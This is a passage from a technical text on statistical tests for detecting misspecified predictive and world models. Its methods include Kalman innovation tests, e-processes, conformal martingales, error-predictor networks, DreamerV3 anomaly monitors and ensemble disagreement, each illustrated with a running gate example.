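Many tracking systems discard measurements that fall too far from the prediction, so the average of ε_t can no longer be interpreted in the usual way. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that the chi-squared reference applies to the full set of innovations, not the accepted subset. Suppose a filter tracks one quantity and discards any measurement with ε_t above 3.84. If the filter were correct, ε_t would average 0.76 over the accepted measurements instead of 1, and the filter would seem to overestimate its errors. If the real errors were twice as large as predicted, ε_t would average 4 over all measurements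 but 1.12 over the accepted ones, which looks nearly right. The discard rate would reveal the fault, because the filter would reject about a third of its measurements instead of a twentieth.

*Optimal state estimation for cavity optomechanical systems* (2015) applies several of these tests to a Kalman filter that tracked a mechanical oscillator in a laboratory using two laser beams. The normalised innovations had a mean close to zero, but their spectrum, which breaks the sequence down by frequency, had two features outside the 95 percent region. Both came from effects the model left out. The same tests found no problems in simulated data from a perfectly matched system, so the tests themselves did not cause the discrepancy.

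### Predictions that are not Gaussian

A mean and a standard deviation don't describe every prediction. The probability integral transform uses the whole predicted distribution. If F_t is the cumulative distribution the model predicted, the transformed outcome is

u_t = F_t(y_t),

the probability the model gave to an outcome no larger than the one that occurred. When a model for a continuous quantity is right, the values u_t are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The tester can check uniformity with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and independence with a Ljung–Box test on the u_t. A histogram with peaks at both ends means the predictions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

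The transform can reveal errors that don't show up in the mean, variance or correlation of the residuals. For the car at the fork, the model predicts a single Gaussian centred between the two lanes. If the turns are unpredictable and equally common, the residuals average zero, are uncorrelated, and have the variance the model predicts. But the transformed outcomes cluster near 0.16 and 0.84 and never fall in the middle, so a test of uniformity would soon detect the error.

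For discrete outcomes, the tester needs a random number to compute u_t. At the gate, u_t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.495 after a closed look, and between 0.495 and 1 after an open look. The values look uniform because the agent predicts the right share of open looks. The added randomness lowers their lag-one autocorrelation to about 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the residuals, and reduces the Ljung–Box statistic to about 9. This still rejects the model, but the plain residuals give a stronger test for binary outcomes.

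### Regressing residuals on what the agent knew

Autocorrelation uses only past residuals. A regression can include other parts of the history, such as the previous state s, the action a and the time:

r_t = β₀ + β₁s_{t−1} + β₂a_{t−1} + β₃t + e_t.

If the model is right, every β is zero and nR² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are inputs. Here n is the number of residuals and R² is the share of their variance that the regression explains. Regressing the gate's residuals on the last look alone gives a slope of 0.40, an R² of 0.16 and an nR² of about 16. Replacing r_t with z_t² tests whether the size of the errors depends on the inputs.

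Least-squares fitting makes a linear model's residuals uncorrelated with its own inputs on the training data, whether or not the model is right. The tester therefore needs fresh data, inputs the model lacks, or transformations of the old inputs, such as the powers of the model's own predictions used in the econometric test RESET. Testing many inputs one at a time also produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated inputs and a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, so it is better to test the inputs jointly.

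### From a pattern to a likely fault

| Pattern in the residuals | First fault to suspect | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over time | A hidden state the model doesn't track | Interpolated inputs, overlapping forecasts |
| Dependence on the action | A wrong causal effect | An unmodelled variable that also drives the agent's choices |
| Spread that changes with the state | A wrong noise model | A wrong mean in some states, or too little data there |
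| Drift over time | A changing world | An agent that is still learning or has moved into new states |

Serial correlation in prediction errors can be harmless. A nine-compartment filter for the COVID-19 epidemic in Italy failed the whiteness test, which checks for correlation over time, even in a synthetic validation. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) traces the failure mostly to one series, whose inputs the researchers had interpolated with smooth curves. The filter estimated that series more accurately than any other, with a relative error of 0.07 percent. Forecasting several steps ahead also produces correlated errors, even when the model is right. If an agent makes a five-step forecast at every step, for example, neighbouring forecasts cover some of the same steps.

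Dependence on actions is harder to interpret. Suppose a second agent has the same model of the gate but goes when its last look showed the gate open and waits otherwise. The last look influences both the agent's choice and the gate's next state, so the model's residuals average about +0.2 when the agent goes and −0.2 when it waits, as if going opened the gate. Adding the last look to the regression wouldn't separate its effect from the action's, because the two match perfectly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves more generally that a failure seen in passive data need not identify its source.

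A model can also ignore actions altogether. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, test for this by shuffling the actions among examples and measuring how much the model's error changes. If the error barely changes, the model makes little use of the actions. Their indicators of error were also larger when more was moving in the scene, so they divided each by the typical amount of motion. Without that correction, a tester could mistake busy scenes for badly modelled ones. Hansen and Wang attribute most of the failures they studied to sparse training data, which more data could fix, so errors concentrated in certain states do not prove a structural fault.

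### Training a second model to predict the errors

A regression finds only the kinds of pattern that the tester writes into it. A more flexible approach is to train a second model on the first one's errors. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, developed one such method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. They wanted a measure of uncertainty that includes misspecification, which the spread of a Bayesian posterior leaves out. Their target is the excess risk, meaning the model's expected loss at an input minus the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer there. With a fixed training set, the method has four steps:

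1. Train the main model.
2. Record its loss on each example in a held-out set.
3. Train an error predictor e(x) to predict that loss from the input x.
4. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the irreducible noise, which gives u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

For log loss, the excess risk is the KL divergence, which is 0.082 nats at the gate. For squared error, it is the squared distance between the predicted and true means, which is 0.04 at the gate. DEUP does not separate structural faults from a shortage of data, since both raise the excess risk, but retraining on more data can help tell them apart.

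The error predictor must be trained on held-out data, because one trained on the main model's training errors would learn to predict small errors. An agent that keeps learning gets held-out data without setting any aside, since each new observation tests the model before the model is trained on it. But the old errors go out of date as the model changes. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs, such as the density of training data near x and the variance of a model fitted to the same data.

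In experiments by Lahlou and colleagues, DEUP was useful for deciding where to explore. It consistently found the highest peak of a ten-dimensional function with many peaks, while a standard Gaussian-process method got stuck. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, an agent that used DEUP to explore learned faster than three alternatives. On a dataset of cancer-drug combinations, DEUP's predicted errors tracked the real ones better than those of several other methods, including ensembles. The researchers also trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for an ensemble of networks, but the two were equally good at recognising that the images were unfamiliar.

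These results provide little evidence about the noise estimate, because the search tasks had no noise and the researchers set a(x) to zero in the drug and image experiments. Where noise matters, they suggest observing several outcomes for the same input and using their variance. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on one outcome per input can estimate only total uncertainty, unless the tester makes assumptions about how the data arise. At the gate, outcomes after the same last look have a variance of about 0.21. Subtracting this from the agent's average squared error of 0.25 gives the correct excess risk of 0.04. Subtracting the agent's own noise estimate would give zero, because that estimate has absorbed the structural error and is also 0.25. However, grouping outcomes by the last look assumes that the last look matters, and an agent in a rich environment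 may never see the same state twice.

Comparing the error predictor with the model's own expected loss avoids the need for a noise estimate. If a model predicts that a gate is open with probability p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p). Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved that if a second model can predict the loss better than this, the first model's probabilities must be wrong on average for some identifiable group of inputs. The converse is also roughly true. They tested four kinds of error predictor on six kinds of classifier, using data on credit defaults and bank marketing. The error predictor's advantage was larger for classifiers that were worse calibrated within subgroups, and almost zero for well-calibrated ones.

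This comparison misses the gate agent's fault. The agent predicts one half, so its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, and no error predictor can improve on the model's own estimate, even with the last look as an input. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions that miss different faults. Predicting the signed residual also works, because it depends on the last look. To detect a structural fault, a tester should probably predict signed errors as well as their size.

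In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) evaluate a predicted state before the real one is observed. They add noise to real next states and train a small network to point back towards the originals. If the network's correction to a world model's prediction is large, the prediction is suspect. In two simulated navigation tasks, the method separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of up to 0.80. The AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance. The version they tested checks only whether the predicted state could follow from the current one under some action, so it would miss the fault at the gate, where both states can always come next.

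*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) tested an error predictor on stock rankings, where the errors are noisy. It adapted DEUP to predict how far each stock's actual rank would be from its predicted rank, and estimated the noise using only data available at the time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was modest, about 0.16 to 0.19. Predicted uncertainty was highest for the stocks with the most extreme scores, partly because a stock predicted to rank near the top or bottom can be wrong by more places. An error predictor can therefore reflect a feature of the loss function instead of a fault in the model.

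A follow-up paper, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), proves a more basic limit. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs keep the same joint distribution, a fixed error predictor that reads only inputs produces the same distribution of scores as before, so pooling the scores cannot reveal the change. In an image experiment, pooled scores detected corrupted pictures with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.5. For the stock ranker, pooled scores identified bad trading days with an AUROC of about 0.55, while a measure of its recent accuracy on real outcomes reached 0.72. The stock results come from historical simulations on at most 100 companies, but the theorem does not depend on them. To detect such a change, an agent or its overseers must keep comparing predictions with actual outcomes.

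## Monitoring surprise while the agent acts

An agent that makes probabilistic predictions can add up its surprise as it acts, with almost no extra computation. An event the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.693 nats, and an event it gave one in a thousand adds 6.9. But the total is hard to interpret, because even a perfect model of a noisy world accumulates surprise at every step.

### Rare events, learning and structural error

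A rare event causes a brief spike in surprise. Parameters that the agent is still learning add surprise that shrinks as data come in. Structural error adds surprise that persists however much the agent learns.

The cost of learning has a simple form. After t observations, the estimate of a parameter is still off by a random amount whose average square shrinks like 1/t. The divergence that results from a small error is proportional to its square, and the constants cancel to leave an expected extra cost of 1/(2t) nats at the next observation. Over n observations this adds up to about ½ ln n, so learning d parameters costs about

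(d/2) ln n

nats in total. Structural error costs a fixed amount per step, which at the gate is 0.082 nats:

| Looks | Cost of learning p, ½ ln n (nats) | Cost of structural error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 101 | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| 1,001 | 3.5 | 82 |
| 10,001 | 4.6 | 823 |

The agent's total log loss on the gate record was 72.1 nats. A forecaster who knew the gate's persistence would still have had a loss of 61.8 nats, because the gate is partly random. Of the remaining 10.3 nats, 8.2 come from structural error and 2.1 from learning p. The formula gives 2.3 nats for learning p because it leaves out a constant.

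The formula assumes far more observations than parameters, so it is of little use for a neural network with millions of weights. Such a network's loss can fall so slowly that a tester may mistake unfinished learning for structural error.

### Two yardsticks for surprise

To tell whether surprise is too high, a tester can compare it with the surprise the model itself predicts. A model that gives outcome y the probability p(y) has an expected surprise of

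H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

which is also called its entropy. If the model is right, actual surprise minus H averages zero over a long record. Suppose a model assumes Gaussian noise with half the real standard deviation. Its surprise will exceed H by 1.5 nats per step on average, and a short record will reveal the fault.

Comparing average surprise with the model's prediction doesn't reveal the problem at the gate. With p at 0.505, seeing the gate open gives a surprise of 0.683 nats and seeing it closed gives 0.703, so the average is 0.693, as the model predicts. The match doesn't require the gate to be open half the time. Whenever p equals the share of looks that found the gate open, the average surprise on the record equals the model's entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Similarly, the Gaussian model's excess of 1.5 nats would have disappeared if the model had estimated its standard deviation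 from the data.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) applies the same measure to language models, calling a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on real text. An earlier paper, *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), tracked the entropy of each successive generated word in two language models, one of them GPT-2. The entropy drifted as the text got longer, whereas in a calibrated model it would have stayed level. A model's one-step predictions can therefore look well calibrated even when its long simulations go wrong. The gate model would pass this test too, since its simulated looks have an entropy of 0.693 nats at any distance.

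The other standard of comparison is a rival predictor, such as the forecaster who knows the gate's persistence and averages 0.611 nats of surprise per step. If a rival consistently predicts better, that is direct evidence that the agent's model could be improved. But a rival that does no better may have the same fault. A later section discusses who could supply a rival predictor.

### A bet against the whole class

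An e-process turns the comparison with a rival into a test that the tester can check at any time. It is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against one member of the class, p = 0.5, at the odds that member implies. The gambler uses the rival forecast q, which gives the gate a probability of 0.7 of keeping its state. After each look, the gambler's money is multiplied by q(y)/p(y), which is 1.4 if the gate stays as it was and 0.6 if it switches.

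If p = 0.5 is right, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the game is fair. It is also fair for any other rival q, because Σ p(y) × q(y)/p(y) = Σ q(y) = 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units, however long the game lasts. If the model is right, the gambler therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20.

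The tester wants to reject every value of p, not just one. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, proved that no single betting game can do this for a sequence of independent binary outcomes. A game that favours the gambler under no value of p can never make money on any sequence at all. Their solution is to play a separate game against each p, with the same forecasts, and count only the smallest fortune. This gives

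E_n = q(y₁, …, y_n) / max_p p(y₁, …, y_n),

the rival's likelihood divided by that of the member that fits the record best. Whichever p is right, E_n never exceeds the gambler's fortune in the game against that p, so Ville's inequality still applies.

For the gate record, E_n is the likelihood ratio given earlier, about 3,700. Under any value of p, the probability that E_n ever gets that high is at most 1 in 3,700. The switch count gave stronger evidence, about 1 in 40,000, but that figure is valid only if the tester fixed the record's length in advance. Someone who repeats an ordinary 5 percent test each time they look at the data, and stops at the first rejection, will almost certainly reject a correct model eventually.

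Log evidence grows by 0.082 nats per step on average, so a bet against p = 0.5 takes about 36 steps to pass 20 (ln 20 ≈ 3.0). The bet against the whole class takes somewhat longer, because p can be adjusted to fit chance runs of open or closed looks. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that for small α, the average number of steps for any test with this guarantee can't be much lower than ln(1/α) divided by the divergence from the nearest member of the class.

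The denominator has to be the best-fitting member rather than the agent's own running predictions. Using those predictions would raise the figure to about 30,000, but only because of the 2.1 nats the agent lost while learning p. A rival that always forecast 0.5 would likewise gain about ½ ln n nats on a learning agent, and could eventually pass any threshold even at a gate with no structural fault.

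The tester must also choose the rival before seeing the data it predicts. The tester can update the rival after each look, provided each forecast uses only earlier looks. Ramdas and colleagues average over all first-order Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Having to learn a chain's two probabilities lowers the log of their e-process by about ln n nats, so on the gate record it reaches about 47 instead of 3,700. It still passes 20, and the tester doesn't need to know the gate's persistence. They also applied it to 4,404 days of rainfall records from North London, and it firmly rejected the hypothesis that the order of wet and dry days is irrelevant.

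The e-process can only detect faults that help its rival predict better. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence that alternates between two 0s and two 1s. The sequence is completely predictable, but the last outcome alone doesn't help predict the next, so the evidence shrinks towards zero. The gate that copies its state from two steps earlier has the same effect. One remedy is to split the initial stake among chains with increasingly long memories. With the weights that Ramdas and colleagues suggest, chains with a memory of two steps get about 15 percent of the stake and have four probabilities to learn. The tester would need roughly 150 looks at the two-step gate for the evidence to pass 20.

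### Conformal test martingales and CUSUM

The e-process requires a likelihood for every member of the class, which many learned world models can't provide. A conformal test martingale needs only a score for how strange each observation is. The tester ranks the newest score among all the scores so far, breaks ties at random, and converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, these p-values are independent and uniform. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the test as a gamble against that uniform distribution. The gambler's money after n steps is

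S_n = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × f_n(p_n),

where each betting function f_i averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 and can depend on the earlier p-values.

At the gate, seeing it open gives a p-value in roughly the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1, and seeing it closed gives one in the upper half. After a p-value in the lower half, the gambler can bet on the next one with the same factors as before, 1.4 on the lower half and 0.6 on the upper. *Conformal testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2021) reports simulations of chains that kept their state with probability 0.6 or 0.9. A general-purpose betting strategy performed poorly, while one designed for the true chain came very close to the likelihood ratio that the e-process uses. So the conformal method also needs a good guess about the fault.

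Conformal tests have two further limits. First, as Ramdas and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only if the decision to stop depends on the p-values alone, whereas an e-process allows any stopping rule. Second, and more important here, the test can't detect a fault that affects every observation equally, because it compares scores with one another. At the fork in the road, the model that predicts a single Gaussian between the lanes is wrong in the same way at every turn. If the turns are independent, its scores are exchangeable, and the test has no power to reject it.

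The method is better suited to detecting change. Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, simulated 10,000 independent outcomes in which the probability of a 1 rose from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through. A fairly simple betting strategy ended with about 10^195 units. The best strategy, which required knowing both probabilities and the time of the change, reached about 10^256. Growth slows after such a change because the new data gradually become what Vovk calls "the new normal". The e-process that Ramdas and colleagues designed for Markov chains passed 10^20 on the same kind of sequence, but it would eventually fall back to zero if the data continued unchanged. They describe an adjustment that would preserve about 10^17 of that peak.

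CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard alarm for changes of this kind. *Testing randomness* (2019) gives a version for any positive betting process S, which raises an alarm at the first step n at which

max S_n / S_i ≥ c, taken over all earlier steps i.

In effect, the tester looks for the starting point that makes the recent evidence strongest, so earlier losses don't count. Suppose the gate is independent for 1,000 steps and then becomes persistent. The gambler who bets on persistence loses about 0.087 nats per step during those 1,000 steps, or 87 in total. An e-process with this fixed rival would need over 1,000 further steps to recover that loss, while CUSUM would start gaining evidence as soon as the gate changed.

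The drawback of CUSUM is that it eventually raises a false alarm even if nothing changes. The tester therefore controls the average time until a false alarm, which is at least c steps for a threshold of c, rather than the probability of ever having one. A threshold of 20 would allow a false alarm about every 20 steps, which is too often for an agent that runs all day. Raising c to 10,000 means waiting for 9.2 nats of evidence, which takes about 112 steps at the gate.

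According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the classical version also makes strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. Conformal versions avoid these assumptions, but *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that existing ones can be slow to react.

### Experiments with DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains an agent largely inside a learned world model. Developers usually discard the world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running as a monitor. At every step, the model predicted the next 16 observations and rewards. Once those steps had passed, the monitor calculated

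e_t = (1/16) Σ |x̂_{t+i} − x_{t+i}|, summed over i = 1 to 16,

where x̂ is the predicted observation and x the real one, and averaged the result over the state variables. It calculated the error in predicted reward in the same way. These errors are not surprise in the strict sense, because they ignore how widely the model's predictions were spread.

| Task | Change | Observation error before | Observation error after |
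|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking figure | Gravity raised by 50 percent | 2 or less | Rose with each fall |
| Simulated robot arm holding a ball | Elbow gear ratio tripled | About 0.4 | About 1.0 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Brief push | Below 0.25 | Peak above 0.5, then back to normal |
| Real quadcopter | Blow from a broomstick | Higher and more variable than in simulation | Clear peak, then back to normal |

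When gravity increased, the walking figure dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up. The model mispredicted the heights of the figure's torso and left leg, but made no notable error in the horizontal position of its right foot. In the robot arm, the largest error was in the rotational velocity of the elbow, where the researchers had made the change. The reward error rose clearly in both tasks. It was less informative for the quadcopter, where it rose slightly after the push in simulation and fell slightly after the real blow. Domberg and Schildbach also pushed a simulated lunar lander that observed the world through images, and a map of the differences between predicted and actual images showed where the unexpected movement was.

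The robot arm also illustrates a problem with fixed thresholds. Its observation error peaked at about 1.5 while it was picking up the ball normally, before the gear change, and was about 1.0 afterward. A threshold high enough to ignore normal pick-ups would therefore have missed the fault. A better monitor would compare each error with what is normal for that stage of the task.

Domberg and Schildbach report that they could not distinguish some changes from noise using the average error, although individual variables often changed noticeably. Global changes such as stronger gravity tended to cause small errors in many variables, and local changes caused larger errors in a few. They suggest monitoring variables separately or in clusters, which would require correcting for the extra false alarms. The experiments show that the method can work, but they are individual demonstrations without measured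 false-alarm rates, so they don't show how reliable it would be in continuous use.

In a follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used the alarm to trigger further training. They kept a rolling average of the observation and reward errors and counted anything more than three standard deviations away as a change. In one test, they put socks on the rear wheels of a one-tenth-scale model car to reduce its grip. Its reward fell by about 20 percent because it sometimes spun out in corners. The average observation error barely changed, but the error in angular velocity had a significant peak.

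### Faults that were there during training

Domberg and Schildbach assume that the world model learned its training data with reasonable accuracy. Their alarm detects departures from normal by comparing the current error with earlier errors, so a structural fault that was already present during training counts as normal.

The agent's average surprise at the gate was 0.693 nats in training and would be the same in deployment, so a monitor would detect nothing. It would also miss many real changes. With p close to 0.5, every observation produces about 0.693 nats of surprise, even if the gate jams open. If the agent had learned the gate's persistence, its normal surprise would have been 0.611 nats per step. A later loss of persistence would then raise it to 0.780, which a monitor could detect. A structural fault can therefore go undetected and also make later changes harder to detect.

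Zollicoffer and colleagues tried to avoid setting a threshold by hand. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used DreamerV2, an earlier version of the same algorithm. It summarises each moment in a latent state z, which it can infer from the history h, the current image x, or both. With h₀ as an empty history, their monitor raises an alarm when

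KL[ p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h) ] > KL[ p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀) ] − KL[ p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x) ].

The left side measures how much the new image changes the prediction made from the history. The right side measures how much the image helps when there is no history. In a familiar environment, a trained model should predict z well from the history, so the left side is small. An unfamiliar event can raise the left side and lower the right.

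The new method's false-alarm rate was at most 1 percent in every unchanged environment tested. An alternative that combined an ensemble of predictors with CUSUM averaged about 28 percent on simulated robots and 31 percent on Atari games, but it detected some changes faster. The new method's ability to detect changes varied widely. On a simulated four-legged robot, its AUROC was at least 0.99 for heavy noise but only 0.51, about chance, for changes in damping.

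The rule still depends on what the agent saw in training, so an alarm can come from missing data. In one grid world, the agent had always approached a door from the same side, and the monitor flagged the back of the door as novel. Training the agent from both sides raised accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

Several monitors from 2026 also rely on a record of normal behaviour. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) monitors robots from outside, without access to their onboard sensors. It estimates each robot's dynamics from recent states and actions, then compares the estimate and the prediction errors with their usual distributions. *FARM* (2026) leaves a trained robotic world model unchanged and trains a small detector to recognise failures from the model's internal states. Such a detector can learn from labelled failures even if the world model's errors look normal, but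 only if someone has already recognised and labelled similar failures.

More elaborate scores don't always outperform plain prediction error. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested monitors on 700 normal and 5,250 artificially altered sequences from a task in which a robot pushes an object. Plain prediction error had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.957 for the maximum of several signals. This shows that prediction error is good at detecting sequences that conflict with the model, whether or not the model is right about the world.

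Monitors that divide current error by normal error have a related weakness. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) tested world models on physically impossible transitions and found errors ten to a thousand or more times their normal level. According to the paper, these ratios are not comparable between models, because a model with almost no normal error can have an enormous ratio without having better dynamics. A structural fault that raises normal error makes the ratio smaller.

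If the agent keeps learning, another clue is whether its prediction error falls back as it gathers data. When Domberg and Schildbach moved their model car from simulation to the real track, its prediction error surged and then fell during about 40,000 steps of further training, but some of the increase remained. They think unmodelled differences between simulation and reality are the likely cause. The remaining increase could also come from ordinary sensor noise, which no model could predict. Another model that predicted the real car better would show that at least part of it was avoidable.

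## Using disagreement within an ensemble

Most of the tests so far compare predictions with what happened. An ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, can reveal a problem before the outcome is known, because models that predict different things cannot all be right. Ensemble disagreement, the spread of their predictions, is a useful sign that an agent has little data about a situation, but it can vanish when every model has the same structural fault.

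### Building an ensemble and measuring its disagreement

There are two common ways to make the models differ. In a deep ensemble, the developer trains the same kind of network several times on the same data, starting from different random weights. In a bootstrap ensemble, each model also gets its own version of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) used bootstrap ensembles to model an agent's surroundings. Each model trains on N transitions drawn with replacement from a record of N, so it sees some transitions several times and misses about 37 percent of them. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) explains that the models will probably make similar predictions where the data support a generalisation, but that models that saw different parts of the data may disagree where the data don't support one.

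The amount of disagreement also depends on how the developer trains the models. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on bootstrap samples increases disagreement, and that batch size, learning rate and weight decay also affect it. Developers usually choose these settings without considering disagreement, so there is no reason to expect the amount to be right.

If model m predicts that action a in state s leads to state f_m(s, a), *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the disagreement of M models as the variance

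u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²,

where μ is their average prediction. When the models predict probabilities, the usual measure is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model,

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m),

which is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts. Suppose two models both give the gate a 0.5 chance of being open. The average forecast and the separate forecasts all have an entropy of 0.693 nats, so I is zero. If one model's forecast is 0.3 and the other's is 0.7, the average is still 0.5, but each separate forecast has an entropy of only 0.611, so I is 0.082 nats. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to several doctors who are all unsure, and the second to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

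### Keeping an agent out of unfamiliar states

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent trains partly on experience simulated with a learned model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy searches for actions with high predicted returns, so it tends to exploit the model's errors. Many methods use disagreement between ensemble members to limit this.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe one such method. Each network trains on a bootstrap sample and predicts the next state as a Gaussian. The variances of those Gaussians represent noise, and the disagreement between the networks represents lack of data. The developer chooses a threshold κ and allows simulation only in the region

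E = { (s, a) : u(s, a) < κ }.

A simulated trajectory stops when it leaves this region or when too many small errors have built up. The region usually grows as the agent collects real data.

After 11 minutes of real-world practice, a small one-wheeled robot trained this way clearly outperformed a conventional controller at racing. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter that keeps the agent away from both failures and regions of high disagreement. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that the filter cut failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures.

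Disagreement indicates how far a model is from the real dynamics if the model has enough capacity to represent them. The method depends on this condition, which Frauenknecht and colleagues state openly. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) is less careful because it counts approximation error, which includes structural error, as part of the uncertainty that bootstrap disagreement captures. The gate shows that this can be wrong.

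### What disagreement measures at the gate

To build a bootstrap ensemble at the gate, the agent can resample its 101 looks with replacement for each copy of its model and set that copy's p to the share of resampled looks that found the gate open. The copies' values of p then have a standard deviation of about 0.05, which falls to about 0.005 after 10,001 looks. But every copy's prediction for the next look is still off by about 0.2, whatever the last look showed. If the copies instead differed only in their initial values of p, they would not disagree at all, because they would all train on the same looks and end at the same p.

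Expressed as mutual information, the bootstrap disagreement is about 1/(2n) nats after n looks, or 0.005 after 101. That equals the expected extra surprise at the next look from having to learn p (see the section on surprise). It does not include the 0.082 nats of extra surprise caused by the structural error. Disagreement therefore measures how much the data leave undecided within the class, not how far the class is from the truth. Kato and colleagues make the same point about ensembles in general, since the models in an ensemble usually come from a single hypothesis class.

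This can make an agent reckless as its data accumulate. Suppose the agent lost 0.9 instead of 1.2 when it found the gate closed, so going was worthwhile whenever the chance of an open gate exceeded 0.474. A cautious agent might subtract twice the disagreement from its forecast before deciding. After 101 looks, the reduced forecast would be about 0.41, and the agent would wait. After 10,001 looks, it would be about 0.49, and the agent would go even right after seeing the gate closed, when going loses 0.33 on average.

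### Bias that the agent mistakes for noise

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) divides a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the world. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the models that training would produce across many possible datasets and random seeds. Variance is how much individual trained models scatter around that average, and it is the only one of the three that disagreement within an ensemble can estimate.

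The bias ends up in the agent's estimate of the noise. If a network predicts both a mean f̂(x) and a noise variance σ̂²(x), the noise variance it learns is, on average,

σ̂²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²,

where f and σ² are the true mean and noise variance. This is why the gate agent's noise estimate includes the squared bias:

| Part of the squared error | True value, 101 looks | Bootstrap estimate, 101 looks | True value, 10,001 looks | Bootstrap estimate, 10,001 looks |
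|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Squared bias | 0.04 | none | 0.04 | none |
| Variance | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.00006 | 0.000025 |

The bootstrap also underestimates the variance, because drawing looks one at a time destroys their order. Drawing blocks of consecutive looks would correct most of the underestimate, but the result would still leave out the bias.

Jiménez and colleagues tested deep ensembles of ten networks on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks failed to follow the oscillations, but they disagreed little there and overestimated the noise. With 500 training points, the variance averaged 0.004 over the test set, a spread of about 0.06. The bias averaged 0.100, and the ensemble overestimated the noise by 0.122.

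The ensemble's disagreement also captured only part of the variance. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full variance at 0.013 by training networks on 20 separate datasets with 10 random seeds each. The networks in a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the predictions would change with different data. A bootstrap ensemble's estimate on this task was no closer, at 0.003. When predicting the duration of New York taxi trips, a deep ensemble had an average variance of 0.0083, compared with about 0.0129 for networks trained on separate parts of the data.

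These experiments don't directly test structural misspecification, because networks of this kind can in principle represent the curve. The bias came mainly from limited data and from regularisation, which discourages complicated fits. It had been 0.147 with 100 training points, so more data was still reducing it. But the formula for the noise estimate applies wherever the bias comes from, and structural bias would not have shrunk to zero with more data.

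Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive a similar three-way split for a large family of loss functions. For log loss, the parts are a bias, the mutual information and the models' average entropy. An agent can compute the mutual information and the entropy from its models alone, but the bias depends on the true distribution, so a better formula for disagreement can't supply it. Rescaling can't supply it either. Heiss and colleagues reduced log loss by up to 15 percent on text classification by using held-out outcomes to adjust an ensemble's noise and disagreement separately, but at the gate, spreading the copies more widely around 0.5 would not make any of their forecasts depend on the last look.

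### When the data never reach the question

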